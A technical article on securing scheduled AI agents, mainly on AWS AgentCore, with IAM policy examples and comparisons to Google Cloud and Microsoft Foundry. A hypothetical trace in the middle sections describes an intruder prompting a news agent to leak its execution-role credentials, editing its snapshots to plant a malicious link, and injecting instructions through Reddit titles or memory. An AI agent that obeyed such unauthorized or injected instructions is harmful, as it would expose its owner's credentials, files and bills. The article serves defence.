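# Who can send prompts to a scheduled AI agent: open entrypoints and invoke permissions

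## How a scheduled agent comes to accept prompts from other callers

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to open web pages, run commands or edit files. Software around the model runs the tools and feeds the results back to it until the task is finished. A timer starts a scheduled agent at set times, with no person present. A typical job is compiling a news digest every few hours.

The timer and the agent are usually separate programs. At the set time, the timer sends the deployed agent a network request that contains the task as ordinary text. Other programs can often send the same kind of request with different text. The agent then carries out their task with the same tools and credentials it uses for the scheduled one. The possible harm depends mostly on who can reach the agent and what its credentials give access to.

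### The parts of a deployed agent

The entrypoint is the function or web address that receives a request and passes its content to the agent. A caller starts the agent and sends it input through an interface called the invocation API. The caller can be a person typing a command, a program, or another cloud service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs AgentCore, a service for hosting agents. The sample request in AWS's *Invoke an AgentCore Runtime agent* consists of the agent's address, a session ID, and a payload with one field named "prompt". The text in that field becomes the agent's task.

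Two checks may protect the entrypoint. Authentication establishes who the caller is, for example from a cryptographic signature or a token from a login service. Authorization then decides whether that caller may do what it asks to do. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that, for callers who present login tokens, AWS validates the token and rejects anonymous requests before it evaluates any access policy. The invoke permission is the right to start a particular agent through its invocation API.

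Once running, the agent acts with a separate set of permissions, which belong to a cloud identity called the execution role. These permissions are the same whoever called the agent, so a caller without permission to read a database may still get its contents from an agent whose execution role has that permission.

### One run of the news agent

In *Build Your Own AI Butler*, a tutorial for AWS, Erik Hanchett builds a small news agent named The Pulse that runs on a managed harness. According to AWS's *AgentCore harness in now generally available* (2026), a harness runs the agent's loop, executes its tools and keeps its state between turns. Hanchett wrote the tutorial during the harness's preview, which began in April 2026, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, and ended that June, so some commands have changed since. The design is still a good example because it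 is short and the code is public.

A run goes like this:

1. On the hour, EventBridge Scheduler, the AWS timer service, starts a small program on Lambda, the AWS service that runs code on demand. This program is the trigger function: it sits between the timer and the agent and builds the request.
2. The trigger function reads the clock. At 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC it picks a sentence that asks for a summary. At every other hour it picks one that asks for a fresh collection of stories. Hanchett wrote both sentences into the code.
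3. It calls InvokeHarness, the harness's invocation API, with the harness's address, a session ID that never changes, the label "scheduler", and the chosen sentence as a user message.
4. The agent works inside a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own processor share, memory and files. On a collection run it opens Hacker News in a managed browser and extracts the top 30 stories. Reddit blocks automated browsers, so the agent fetches Reddit's feeds with a shell command instead.
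5. It saves the results as a snapshot under /mnt/data, a folder that outlives the run, and compares them with the previous hour's snapshot if there is one.
6. On a summary run it reads the last six hours of snapshots, ranks the stories and writes a digest. Its reply streams back to the trigger function, which fetches a bot token from a secrets store and posts the reply to the owner's chat on Telegram, a messaging app.

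Only the trigger function reads the Telegram token, so the token never enters the agent's machine. The agent does keep its files, because its session ID is fixed. AWS's *Environment and filesystem* explains that files in session storage persist across stops and restarts for calls that carry the same ID. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) gives the limit as 14 days of idle time, which an agent that runs every hour never reaches.

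Hanchett's arrangement is common, and AWS publishes others like it. In *Invoke AI Agent with Amazon EventBridge Scheduler*, Paloth also puts a Lambda function between the timer and an agent, and has it send a task payload on a recurring schedule.

### The schedule is one caller among several

A schedule is a standing instruction to send a request. AWS's *Using EventBridge Scheduler* describes schedules that deliver a task to a chosen API at set times, each using its own role that permits the delivery. Creating a schedule adds a caller without removing access from anyone who could already call the API.

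In the tutorial, Hanchett deploys the agent and calls it from the command line before any schedule exists. These test calls contain the same two sentences that the trigger function will later send, under the same "scheduler" label, and Hanchett tells readers to give the trigger function the session ID they have been testing with. Hanchett then makes a different kind of call, labelled "demo-user", to ask what is trending in AI, and the agent answers from its saved snapshots. Hanchett intended the agent to take such questions, and its standing instructions include an interactive mode for them alongside the modes for collecting and summarising.

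The trigger function and the agent also have separate time limits, of 15 and 30 minutes. Hanchett notes that if the agent outlasts the function, it continues in the background. Taking the project down requires two commands, one for the schedule and one for the agent. An owner who removed only the schedule would leave an agent that still answered calls.

The trigger function's code ignores any input, so a person who starts it early can only make it send one of the two fixed sentences. A direct call to InvokeHarness, however, can carry any message. AWS's *InvokeHarness* also lists optional fields that override the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools, the model, the time limit and the number of steps for that call. The instructions Hanchett wrote for the agent's three modes are therefore defaults that another caller can replace.

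Little on the receiving side would catch an unsuitable task. According to AWS's *Security and access controls*, the harness checks that a request has the right structure but does not inspect what a prompt means or restrict how the agent behaves. It refuses requests that try to dispatch a tool directly, so a caller has to ask the model to use the tool. AWS leaves other input validation to the customer, and states that any identity that passes authentication and authorization has access to the full session, including its tools.

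The "scheduler" label cannot distinguish the timer's calls from others, because the caller supplies it. The label fills a field named actorId, which AWS's *Memory* describes as a value passed with the call that selects whose stored conversations the agent loads. Hanchett's manual tests pass "scheduler" from a laptop, and the agent treats them the same way as the timer's calls.

### One unwanted prompt, traced through the design

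The analysis below traces what one unwanted request could do, based on Hanchett's published code and AWS's documentation. It does not describe a reported attack.

Suppose the same AWS account also holds a reporting script whose role may invoke every agent in the account, although it needs only one. An intruder who takes over the script needs the news agent's address to call it, and also needs the session ID to reach its files. The ID contains a long random string, which makes it impractical to guess. But the trigger function keeps the ID in an environment variable, and Hanchett warns that anyone with console access can read those variables, which is why the Telegram token is stored elsewhere. Without the ID, the intruder can still call the agent, but in a new session with an empty folder.

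The intruder now asks the agent to report everything in its digests and to edit the latest snapshot. AWS verifies the signature of the script's role, confirms that the role has permission, and passes the well-formed request to the agent.

The owner pays for whatever the model does in response to the intruder's prompt. Hanchett estimates that an ordinary collection run uses 10,000 to 15,000 tokens (the word fragments by which model providers bill), and caps each run at 75 steps and 30 minutes. A caller can override both caps and the choice of model, so the intruder could pick a more expensive model and let it run longer.

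The agent streams its reply to whoever made the call, in this case the intruder. Nothing appears in Telegram because the call bypasses the trigger function. The digests here contain public headlines, so exposing them does little harm. The agent's memory may be more personal, because it keeps what the owner has asked. An intruder who passed "demo-user" as the label, along with the session ID, would make the agent load that conversation.

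A caller may also be able to obtain the agent's credentials. AWS's *Tools* explains that shell and file-editing tools are on in every session unless the owner restricts them, and the tutorial's configuration doesn't. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* adds that any code inside the microVM can get the execution role's credentials from a local metadata service. A prompt that gets the agent to run the right command could therefore return those credentials in the reply, and the caller could use them elsewhere. The model might refuse to run the command, but AWS warns of another route that doesn't depend on how the model responds. In one of the supported model configurations, a caller can make the harness send its signed model-provider request, which includes session credentials, to an address the caller chooses.

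The access those credentials give depends on the role. AWS's sample execution role for a harness can call models, start browser sessions, write logs, and read or delete the agent's memory records. A caller could use these permissions to cause a nuisance and run up a bill. A scheduled agent that reconciles invoices would need a role that can read financial records, and the same prompt sent to that agent would reach them.

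An edited snapshot affects later runs. If the intruder has inserted a story with an invented score and a link to a malicious page, the next collection run compares its findings with the altered file. The next summary run reads that file along with the other snapshots from the last six hours and may rank the story near the top. If it does, the trigger function posts the story to Telegram, and the owner receives a malicious link from their own bot at the usual hour, from a run that the real timer started. Messages to the agent can also persist. With memory switched on, the agent loads the stored history for a given label and session before it reasons, so a message sent as "scheduler" becomes part of the history that later scheduled runs load.

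Of these effects, the altered file seems the hardest to notice, because every call after the first is legitimate. It is also the one the model is least likely to refuse to carry out, because the agent routinely edits files in that folder and the request doesn't have to look hostile.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which Hardy calls "nearly true," about a compiler at a time-sharing company in the 1970s. The compiler let each user name a file for debugging output. It also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not touch. In the attack described in UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* lecture slides, a user named the billing file as the place for the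 debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data were lost.

The user in this story was entitled to run the compiler. Similarly, an invoke permission determines who may start an agent, but not what the agent should do for them with its own authority. AWS advises owners to give the execution role no more privileges than the callers who can invoke the agent. Where that holds for every caller, nobody gains new access by going through the agent, though the bill and the stored files remain exposed. An agent is also harder to protect than Hardy's compiler, because its input is a whole task in free text, while the compiler's one risky input was a file name that a programmer could have checked.

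Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. The text's author needs no invoke permission. For example, the news agent fetches Reddit posts every hour, and someone could write a post whose title reads like an order to the agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the weakness to the models, which do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore suggests treating the problem as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

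An unwanted caller's prompt can have the same effects as an injected one, but it reaches the agent by a different route. Restricting who may invoke the news agent doesn't stop it from reading an injected prompt in a Reddit title, and a caller who sends a prompt directly bypasses any screening of web pages. A caller can also plant an injection in the stored files by writing an instruction into a snapshot that the next scheduled run will read.

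### Three conditions that get called "unauthenticated"

People may call an agent "unauthenticated" when they mean any of three different faults, and the cure for one can leave the others untouched.

An open endpoint answers any caller who can reach it over the network, without credentials. The news agent as Hanchett built it has no open endpoint, because AWS requires a signed request or a valid token for every InvokeHarness call. But Hanchett plans to add two-way chat through a public web address, with a second Lambda function behind it that calls the agent. If that function forwarded every message without checking the sender, the public address would be an open endpoint. Strangers could then prompt the agent through it, while AWS would receive only properly signed calls from the function.

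An over-broad grant gives invoke permission to authenticated callers that do not need it, like the reporting script in the trace. AWS authenticates the calling role correctly. The fault is in the role's authorization, so stricter login requirements will not fix it. Such grants can start as a convenience. AWS warns that the access policies its command-line tool generates are broad, meant for development and testing, and unsuitable for production.

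The remaining fault is that nobody verifies an identity the caller supplies. A caller can authenticate as one party and then name another in the request. The actorId label has this fault, and so does the session ID. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, AgentCore checks the session ID's format but not whether it belongs to the caller. This matters most where one backend program calls the agent for many people, because every request then reaches AWS from the same caller. Unless the backend prevents it, a user who supplies someone else's session ID can enter that person's session.

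The general invocation API has a similar field, a header that names the user the caller is acting for. Callers need an additional permission to set it, according to AWS's *InvokeAgentRuntime*, but having that permission does not prove that the name is right. When an agent uses the name to fetch that user's access tokens for other services, AWS treats it as an opaque string and does not check it against a login service. AWS advises deriving the name from the caller's verified identity so that one user cannot impersonate another.

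An owner investigating an incident would see the difference by comparing CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, with the agent's own memory. CloudTrail records a call's authenticated identity and session ID in the same entry, so it would show that the reporting script's role made a call in the news agent's session. The agent's memory would show only another message from "scheduler".

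## Checking named callers: invoke permissions on AWS

CloudTrail can identify the reporting script's role because AWS authenticated that role before the news agent received the prompt. One view, which builds on this check, is that a scheduled agent's API is safe to leave running if the platform authenticates every caller and very few callers have invoke permission.

This approach suits a scheduled agent because so few callers need access. A customer-service bot has to accept text from thousands of strangers, but only the trigger function and occasionally the owner need to call the news agent. AWS checks the caller's identity against written rules before the model runs, so a caller who fails the check can't read a file or spend the owner's money on tokens. The check gives the same result every time, however the prompt is worded, whereas a model may refuse a harmful prompt and later follow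 a reworded version. Owners also have little to learn, since the same rules already protect their databases and file stores. AWS compares the harness to older services that accept payloads from authorised callers, such as Lambda and the message queue SQS.

AWS relies heavily on this check. Its security boundary for an agent consists of authentication and microVM isolation, and AWS states that the managed harness adds no further layer between the caller and the microVM. AWS recommends combining a short list of callers with other measures, such as a narrow execution role and input validation.

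### Two ways to prove who is calling

AgentCore accepts two kinds of credentials. By default, the caller uses an identity in IAM, the AWS service that manages users, roles and permissions, and signs each request with a secret key under a scheme called Signature Version 4 (SigV4). According to AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth*, this works without any configuration. The news agent's trigger function signs its requests this way, using its own role's credentials.

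The alternative is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed statement that a login service, or identity provider, issues to a person or program. The caller sends the token with the request, and AgentCore checks its issuer, signature and expiry. AWS recommends signed requests for services that call each other inside AWS, and tokens for people who log in through an identity provider. AWS's *AgentCore harness vs. Runtime* lists both methods for harnesses and for agents that run the owner's code, but each deployed version of an agent can accept only one.

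A valid token proves only that the provider issued it. A company's provider may issue tokens to every employee, for dozens of applications, so the owner has to specify which tokens the agent should accept. AgentCore offers five settings for this:

- The discovery URL identifies the provider. The issuer named in the token must match it.
- Allowed audiences are the services for which the provider may have issued the token.
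- Allowed clients are the applications that may have obtained it.
- Allowed scopes are the kinds of access the token may carry.
- Required custom claims are any other facts the token must contain, such as a department name.

AWS advises owners to fill in all five settings. Its sample deployment sets only the discovery URL and one allowed client, which is fine for a demonstration. But if all employees logged in through that client, they could all prompt the agent. To make a token-based agent answer only its scheduler, an owner would register a client that only the scheduler uses and require a scope that the provider grants to no other application. Anyone who holds a token can use it until it expires, which is after 60 minutes by default in AWS's example.

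### How AWS evaluates a signed request

AWS checks two kinds of policy to decide what an authenticated caller may do. An identity-based policy is attached to a user or role and lists the actions that user or role may take and on which resources. A resource-based policy is attached to the agent and lists who may use the agent. Both are written in JSON, a plain-text data format, and identify a resource by its Amazon Resource Name (ARN), a unique address.

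AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains how AWS evaluates the two kinds of policy together. A policy is silent about a caller if it neither allows nor denies the caller's request.

| Identity-based policy | Resource-based policy silent | Resource-based policy allows | Resource-based policy denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Allows | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
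| Denies | Refused | Refused | Refused |

AWS refuses a request that no policy allows, which it calls default deny. An "allow" in either policy lets the caller in, unless some policy contains an explicit deny, which overrides every allow.

AgentCore hosts each agent as a runtime with one or more endpoints, which are addresses that lead to particular versions of the agent. The DEFAULT endpoint always leads to the latest version. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* lists both the runtime and the endpoint as required resources for InvokeAgentRuntime, the general invocation API, so a policy that allows the action only on the runtime's ARN is too narrow. Classmethod's *[Update] IAM authentication is now available for MCP Server targets* adds an asterisk to the end of the runtime's ARN so that the policy also covers the endpoint.

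The rule that either policy can allow a call applies only within one AWS account. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes a software company that shares one agent with two customers, each with its own AWS account. A customer's role can call the agent only if the customer's account allows it and the software company's policies allow it on both the runtime and the endpoint. Callers from other accounts therefore have no access unless the owner deliberately grants it. Within the owner's account, a caller needs only one policy that allows the call, and that policy may be much older than the agent.

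### Why an allow for the scheduler excludes nobody

An owner who wants only the scheduler to call an agent can't ensure this with a resource-based policy that allows the trigger function's role and mentions no other caller. Such a policy doesn't remove access that other callers already have. The reporting script from the earlier example has an identity-based policy that lets it invoke every agent in the account. According to AWS's table, a call is allowed if an identity-based policy allows it and the resource-based policy doesn't mention the caller, so the script can still invoke the agent.

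Other identities in the account may be in the same position as the script. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* tells AgentCore console users to attach the ready-made BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess policy, and warns that it grants broad permissions. A developer given that policy to work on one agent can probably access the others too. Administrators usually have permission for everything.

The same AWS documentation contains a sentence that seems to contradict the table. It states that for calls to a runtime, the runtime's resource-based policy "must allow the action (if a policy exists)", and it repeats the condition for the endpoint. Taken literally, this means AWS should refuse the reporting script, because the runtime has a policy and that policy doesn't allow the script. The same passage also requires an identity-based allow in every case, while the table shows that a resource-based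 allow is enough on its own. The table and the sentence were both in the January 2026 version and were still there in June.

A published test supports the table. Kamino (2025), in *[Update] I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime after it added support*, put a Lambda function in front of a small weather agent and attached a policy to the agent's DEFAULT endpoint. The policy's only statement denied every identity except the Lambda function's role, and the policy had no allow statement. If an existing policy had to allow each caller, the function's call should have failed. It succeeded, so the function's identity-based permission was enough. This was one test of one endpoint policy in December 2025, and it covers only callers in the agent's own account.

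AWS tells owners who want to reserve a runtime for one role to allow that role and deny every other identity. Without the deny, a permissive identity-based policy elsewhere could let in a caller that the runtime's own policy doesn't mention.

It is safe to write policies that work under both readings. An owner who wants to let a caller in should allow the call in the caller's identity-based policy, for both the runtime and the endpoint, and also in any resource-based policy attached to either. The owner should block a caller with an explicit deny and never rely on a policy simply not mentioning that caller.

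### The actions that need covering

AWS divides the right to start an agent into several actions, and a deny on one doesn't automatically cover the rest.

| Action | What it permits | Other invoke action required |
|---|---|---|
| InvokeHarness | Sending a prompt to a harness | InvokeAgentRuntime |
| InvokeAgentRuntime | Sending a prompt to a runtime | None |
| InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser | Adding a header that names a user | InvokeAgentRuntime |
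| InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand | Running a single shell command in a session | InvokeAgentRuntime, on a harness |
| InvokeAgentRuntimeCommandShell | Opening an interactive shell in a session | None, on a harness |

As the last row shows, the interactive shell needs only its own action in the permissions that AWS lists for harness callers. Denying InvokeAgentRuntime would stop prompts and single commands, but a caller with permission for the interactive shell could still open one and reach the agent's files and credentials without involving the model. AWS advises owners to restrict both command actions separately, because not everyone who may prompt an agent should be able to run commands on its machine. It also recommends denying InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser for any agent that doesn't need the header.

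AWS had one action for invoking a runtime in November 2025 and listed six by June 2026, including two for WebSocket connections, which stay open so that both sides can keep sending messages. A deny statement that named every such action in November 2025 would miss the ones added since. Kamino similarly warns that an owner can block one path and leave another open, and suggests checking which actions apply to each way of calling the agent.

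### A policy for the news agent

The news agent should have two callers, the trigger function and the owner, who tests it and asks it questions by hand. The simplest way to give the owner access is one operator role, which they assume when needed. In the JSON below, names in capitals are placeholders for the real ARNs.

#### The trigger function's grant

Hanchett gives the trigger function's role two actions on two resources, the harness and the runtime beneath it. As a policy, the grant looks like this:

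```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": [
      "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeHarness",
      "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime"
    ],
    "Resource": ["HARNESS_ARN", "RUNTIME_ARN"]
  }]
}
```

This is a good grant because it names one agent instead of using a wildcard and leaves out the command actions. Anyone who took over the trigger function could prompt the news agent but could not use the role to open a shell in its machine or call other agents. The operator role needs a similar grant, plus the command actions if the owner wants to inspect files directly, as Hanchett does in the tutorial.

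The reporting script should also have had a grant this narrow. Limiting the script to the one agent it needs would stop it from calling the news agent, even without an explicit deny. Owners should narrow permissions first, but that fixes only the identities they know about, and a colleague can still attach a broad policy to a new role. An explicit deny also covers identities that don't exist yet.

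#### The deny on the runtime

AWS's documented place for such a deny is a resource-based policy on the runtime. This one adapts AWS's example to two permitted roles and to all six invoke actions:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "OnlySchedulerAndOperator",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": { "AWS": "*" },
    "Action": [
      "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime",
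      "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser",
      "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand",
      "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeCommandShell",
      "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeWithWebSocketStream",
      "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeWithWebSocketStreamForUser"
    ],
    "Resource": "RUNTIME_ARN",
    "Condition": {
      "ArnNotEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalArn": ["TRIGGER_ROLE_ARN", "OPERATOR_ROLE_ARN"]
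      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The condition applies the deny to any caller whose ARN matches neither role. Listing a role there doesn't grant it access, so each role still needs its own allow. To follow the stricter reading of AWS's text, the owner would add a second statement allowing InvokeAgentRuntime for the same two roles and attach a matching policy to the DEFAULT endpoint.

The endpoint's copy of the policy has to contain the endpoint's own ARN. AWS's examples in January 2026 used a bare asterisk as the resource, but AWS now rejects that, so policies copied from older tutorials will fail. AWS is also inconsistent about how to write an endpoint's ARN. One example has "endpoint" before the name, while AWS's list of resource types has "runtime-endpoint", as does Kamino's working policy.

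#### The harness needs its own deny

The policy above is harder to apply to the news agent than to an ordinary runtime, because the agent's callers use InvokeHarness and AWS does not include harnesses among the resources that can carry a resource-based policy. AWS's *HarnessAgentCoreRuntimeEnvironment* shows that every harness has an underlying runtime with its own ARN, so the policy can be attached to that runtime. But it is not clear that AWS checks the policy when somebody calls the harness. AWS says that InvokeHarness requires both InvokeHarness and InvokeAgentRuntime permission "on the harness ARN", so a deny on the runtime's ARN may not apply to these calls.

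Hanchett's grant may show the same problem. It doesn't name an endpoint, as a grant for direct runtime calls must, yet the trigger function's calls succeed. AWS evidently checks harness calls somewhat differently from direct ones, or at least did during the preview.

A more dependable deny would name the harness itself. Companies that manage several AWS accounts together can write one as a service control policy, which sets limits on every user and role in an account. Hanchett ran into such a policy while building the news agent, when it blocked a cheaper model. A service control policy has no "Principal" line, because it already applies to everyone in the account:

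```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "OnlySchedulerAndOperator",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "bedrock-agentcore:Invoke*",
    "Resource": ["HARNESS_ARN", "HARNESS_ARN/*"],
    "Condition": {
      "ArnNotEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalArn": ["TRIGGER_ROLE_ARN", "OPERATOR_ROLE_ARN"]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The asterisk after "Invoke" covers every action whose name starts with "Invoke", including any that AWS adds later. The second resource covers extra endpoints on the harness. Service control policies don't restrict the organisation's management account, so the agent should run in a different account. An owner with a single account and no organisation can't use this policy, and has to either narrow the identity-based policies one by one or attach the deny to each user and role that has broad access.

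#### Who can call before and after

The table shows how two changes affect seven callers. The first is a resource-based policy that allows only the trigger function's role. The second adds the deny statements, which are assumed to cover calls to the harness as well as to the runtime.

| Caller | Permission it already has | Before | With the allow only | With the denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger function's role | This agent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
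| Operator role | This agent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reporting script's role | Every agent in the account | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Administrator's everyday role | Everything in the account | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Another role in the account | No agents | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Role in another AWS account | This agent, in its own account's policy | Refused | Refused | Refused |
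| Anyone without credentials | None | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Only the deny statements change anything. The owner should still test them, because AWS's text is not entirely clear about the harness. Kamino's test is a good model because it tried one caller that should succeed and one that should fail. Before the policy, both the Lambda function and an administrator in the AWS console could call the weather agent. Afterwards, the function still could, but AWS refused the administrator. For the news agent, the owner would start the trigger function by hand and call the agent as the operator, both of which should work. The owner would then try a prompt and an interactive shell from an administrator's everyday role, and AWS should refuse both. The permitted callers need testing too, because a deny this broad could block AgentCore's own call from the harness to the runtime, and the owner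 would otherwise first notice when a digest failed to arrive.

#### What the policy depends on

AWS warns that any identity able to assume a permitted role can invoke the agent as that role, so the deny depends on controlling who can assume the two named roles. Each role's trust policy determines this. The operator role's policy should name particular people, and the trigger function role's policy should name only Lambda. Administrators can usually change a trust policy to restore their own access, but the deny still stops them from invoking the agent by accident and adds a step to a deliberate call.

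Some people can bypass the deny rule without holding either role. Anyone with permission to edit the schedule or the trigger function's code can change what the trusted caller sends. Anyone with permission to edit the agent's resource-based policy can remove the deny rule, possibly by mistake. AWS notes that the command for setting a policy replaces the whole document, so uploading a file that contains only a new rule would erase the old ones.

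Owners can also restrict where calls come from. One customer in AWS's example is a healthcare company that must keep its traffic inside a private network, so the policy denies its role whenever a request arrives from anywhere else. AWS also denies requests that contain no information about a private network. A thief who copied the role's credentials to a laptop could not use them from there. The news agent's trigger function would have to run inside a private network to satisfy the rule, which is a lot of work to protect public headlines. The rule would make more sense for an agent that reconciles invoices.

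None of this transfers directly to an agent that accepts JWTs, because its callers have no IAM identity for a policy to name. AWS requires a wildcard as the principal and offers network conditions instead. The permitted callers then have to be listed in the token settings. A deny statement with a "not equal" condition on aws:PrincipalArn would probably refuse every caller, because AWS leaves that field empty for token callers and the condition also matches an empty field.

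### Putting a gateway in front

An owner with many callers may want finer control than allowing or blocking each one. AWS offers a gateway, a separate service that receives requests and forwards the acceptable ones to the agent. According to AWS, a gateway can apply rules about which callers may use which agents, screen requests and responses for unwanted content, and pass traffic through the owner's code for inspection. These checks run outside the agent's machine, so a prompt that takes control of the agent can't switch them off.

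Adding a gateway leaves the agent's original address working. Suppose a company puts an invoice agent behind a gateway that rejects any request to change bank details. The reporting script can still send that request straight to InvokeAgentRuntime. The gateway never receives it, so the rule never applies and the gateway's logs would show nothing unusual.

Owners therefore have to make the agent refuse calls that don't come through the gateway. For an agent that takes signed requests, AWS uses the pattern from the news agent, with the gateway's role as the only permitted caller. AWS also tells owners to restrict that role's trust policy so that only their own gateway can assume it. AWS's sample policy denies only InvokeAgentRuntime, so an owner who copies it should also deny the command actions. Otherwise, a role with permission for the interactive shell could still bypass the gateway.

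For an agent that takes JWTs, the owner enters the gateway's ARN or workload identity name in the allowedWorkloadConfiguration setting. The agent then accepts a request only if the gateway appears in the chain of identities attached to that request. It refuses users who call it directly, even with a valid token. AWS explains that the gateway marks the source of each request it forwards, and the runtime checks that mark when the request arrives.

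Before late 2025, owners could not block direct calls by setting a policy on the agent. AWS's list of actions from November 2025 included none for setting a resource-based policy on an agent. In December, Kamino noticed that AWS had added the feature and explained that, before then, anyone with the necessary IAM permissions could call the agent directly, even with a proxy in place. AWS's *PutResourcePolicy* at first covered only runtimes and gateways. Before the feature existed, an owner could still remove the permission from every user and role that held it, or have the organisation's administrators deny it centrally, but changing the proxy would not help. Designs from that period may still allow direct calls, because AWS did not add policies to existing agents when it released the feature.

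Closing the direct route makes the gateway's own check more important. Trend Micro, a security company, tells customers to look for gateways whose authorization type is "None", because any caller can use them. The gateway signs its calls to the agent with its own role, so even a perfect invoke policy on the agent wouldn't block a stranger's request sent through an open gateway.

Kamino's demonstration had this gap because the public web address in front of the Lambda function accepted a request that carried no signature, token or key. After Kamino added the deny, AWS refused a logged-in administrator, but anyone who knew the web address could still have prompted the agent. This did no harm in a short test with a weather agent. Hanchett's planned two-way chat would have the same gap unless the function behind it checked who sent each message, because that function's role would be on the agent's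 list of permitted callers.

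## Checking named callers on other platforms and self-hosted servers

An owner who moved the news agent off AWS would still want only the timer and one person to be able to call it, but the defaults would be different. Google Cloud rejects callers without credentials, but accepts calls from the project's editors as well as from the timer. On Microsoft Foundry, the owner grants access to a whole project of agents at once. A self-hosted server for LangGraph, an agent framework from the company LangChain, doesn't check who is calling until the owner adds code to do so.

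### Google Cloud

Cloud Run is a Google service that runs a program and gives it a web address, so it could host the news agent. Every Cloud Run service is private by default, so a request without credentials fails. An owner can turn off the credential check if the organisation allows it, which gives the agent an open endpoint.

Four groups can call a private service: Project Owners, Project Editors, Cloud Run Admins and Cloud Run Invokers. Owner and Editor are basic roles. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, basic roles apply across a whole project, the container in which customers group their resources. As on AWS, giving the timer access doesn't remove anyone else's, so a reporting script that ran as an Editor could still prompt the news agent. The simplest remedy is to put the agent in its own project with very few Owners and Editors.

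Google's timer, Cloud Scheduler, can call the agent directly, so the owner doesn't need a trigger function. It proves its identity through a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. The steps in Google Cloud's *Use authentication with HTTP targets* are:

1. The owner creates a service account in the same project as the timer job and grants it the Invoker role on the one service it should call.
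2. In the timer job, the owner enters the account's email address and an audience, usually the agent's web address.
3. At the set time, Cloud Scheduler creates a token for that account and sends it with the request.
4. Cloud Run verifies the token and checks that the account has the Invoker role.

This command makes the grant for a service named news-agent:

```bash
gcloud run services add-iam-policy-binding news-agent \
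    --member=serviceAccount:news-timer@PROJECT_ID.iam.gserviceaccount.com \
    --role=roles/run.invoker
```

If the agent runs outside Google Cloud, its server has to verify the token. Google signs tokens for every customer's service accounts, so a server that checked only the signature would also accept requests from a stranger's timer. The server must also check the account's email address and the audience.

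Google Cloud's *Running services on a schedule* describes how a timer job can carry a request body, so the owner can store the prompt in the job. Anyone who can edit the job can change the prompt. A colleague with the Service Account User role on the job's service account could also create a second job with different text and attach the same account to it. The owner should give that role to as few people as possible. When trimming permissions, the owner should keep the Cloud Scheduler Service Agent role, which Google grants to its own internal account, because the timer's authenticated calls fail without it.

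Google also runs agents on a managed service called Agent Runtime, where callers need the permission aiplatform.reasoningEngines.query. Google Cloud's *Share an agent* tells owners to create a custom role that contains only this permission and to grant that role on one agent. Google's APIs expect OAuth tokens instead of OpenID Connect (OIDC) tokens, so a timer that calls Agent Runtime directly has to send an OAuth token.

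Google warns that Agent Runtime gives only "coarse access control". Most agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit are designed to run behind a trusted program that chooses the user and the session. A caller with the query permission can also choose both, much as a caller can fill in AgentCore's actorId label. Google advises against giving untrusted callers direct access to these agents.

### Microsoft Foundry

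Foundry is Microsoft's service for building and hosting agents. It gives each new agent a working endpoint immediately, without a separate publishing step. By default, callers must log in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and hold the Foundry User role on the agent's project. The endpoint does not accept API keys.

The Foundry User role gives a timer more access than it needs. It covers every agent in the project and lets its holders create agents, add new versions of existing ones and choose which version the endpoint serves. A script that needed only to prompt the news agent could also replace the agent's instructions. The endpoint serves the newest version by default, so the next scheduled run would follow the new instructions. Pinning the endpoint to an older version protects against accidents, but anyone with the same role can undo the pin.

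Azure's general Owner and Contributor roles do not let people interact with agents, but an Owner can assign the Foundry User role to anyone, including themselves. Google's project Owners and Editors, by contrast, can call a Cloud Run service.

Microsoft recommends custom roles that separate creating agents from invoking them. Owners should write such a role from scratch, because Microsoft's sample custom role is meant for people who build agents and allows every agent action. The sample role also lets its holder list the account's keys. Wherever Foundry accepts those keys, they give full access regardless of role.

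Microsoft's older publishing model, which still works, lets owners grant narrower access. It creates a separate resource, called an Agent Application, for each published agent. An owner can give a caller a role with only the invoke permission on that resource and no access to the project. Microsoft's *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience* tells owners to assign callers a role on the project instead. A caller who had access only to the news agent would then have access to every agent in the same project, unless the owner gives the news agent its own project.

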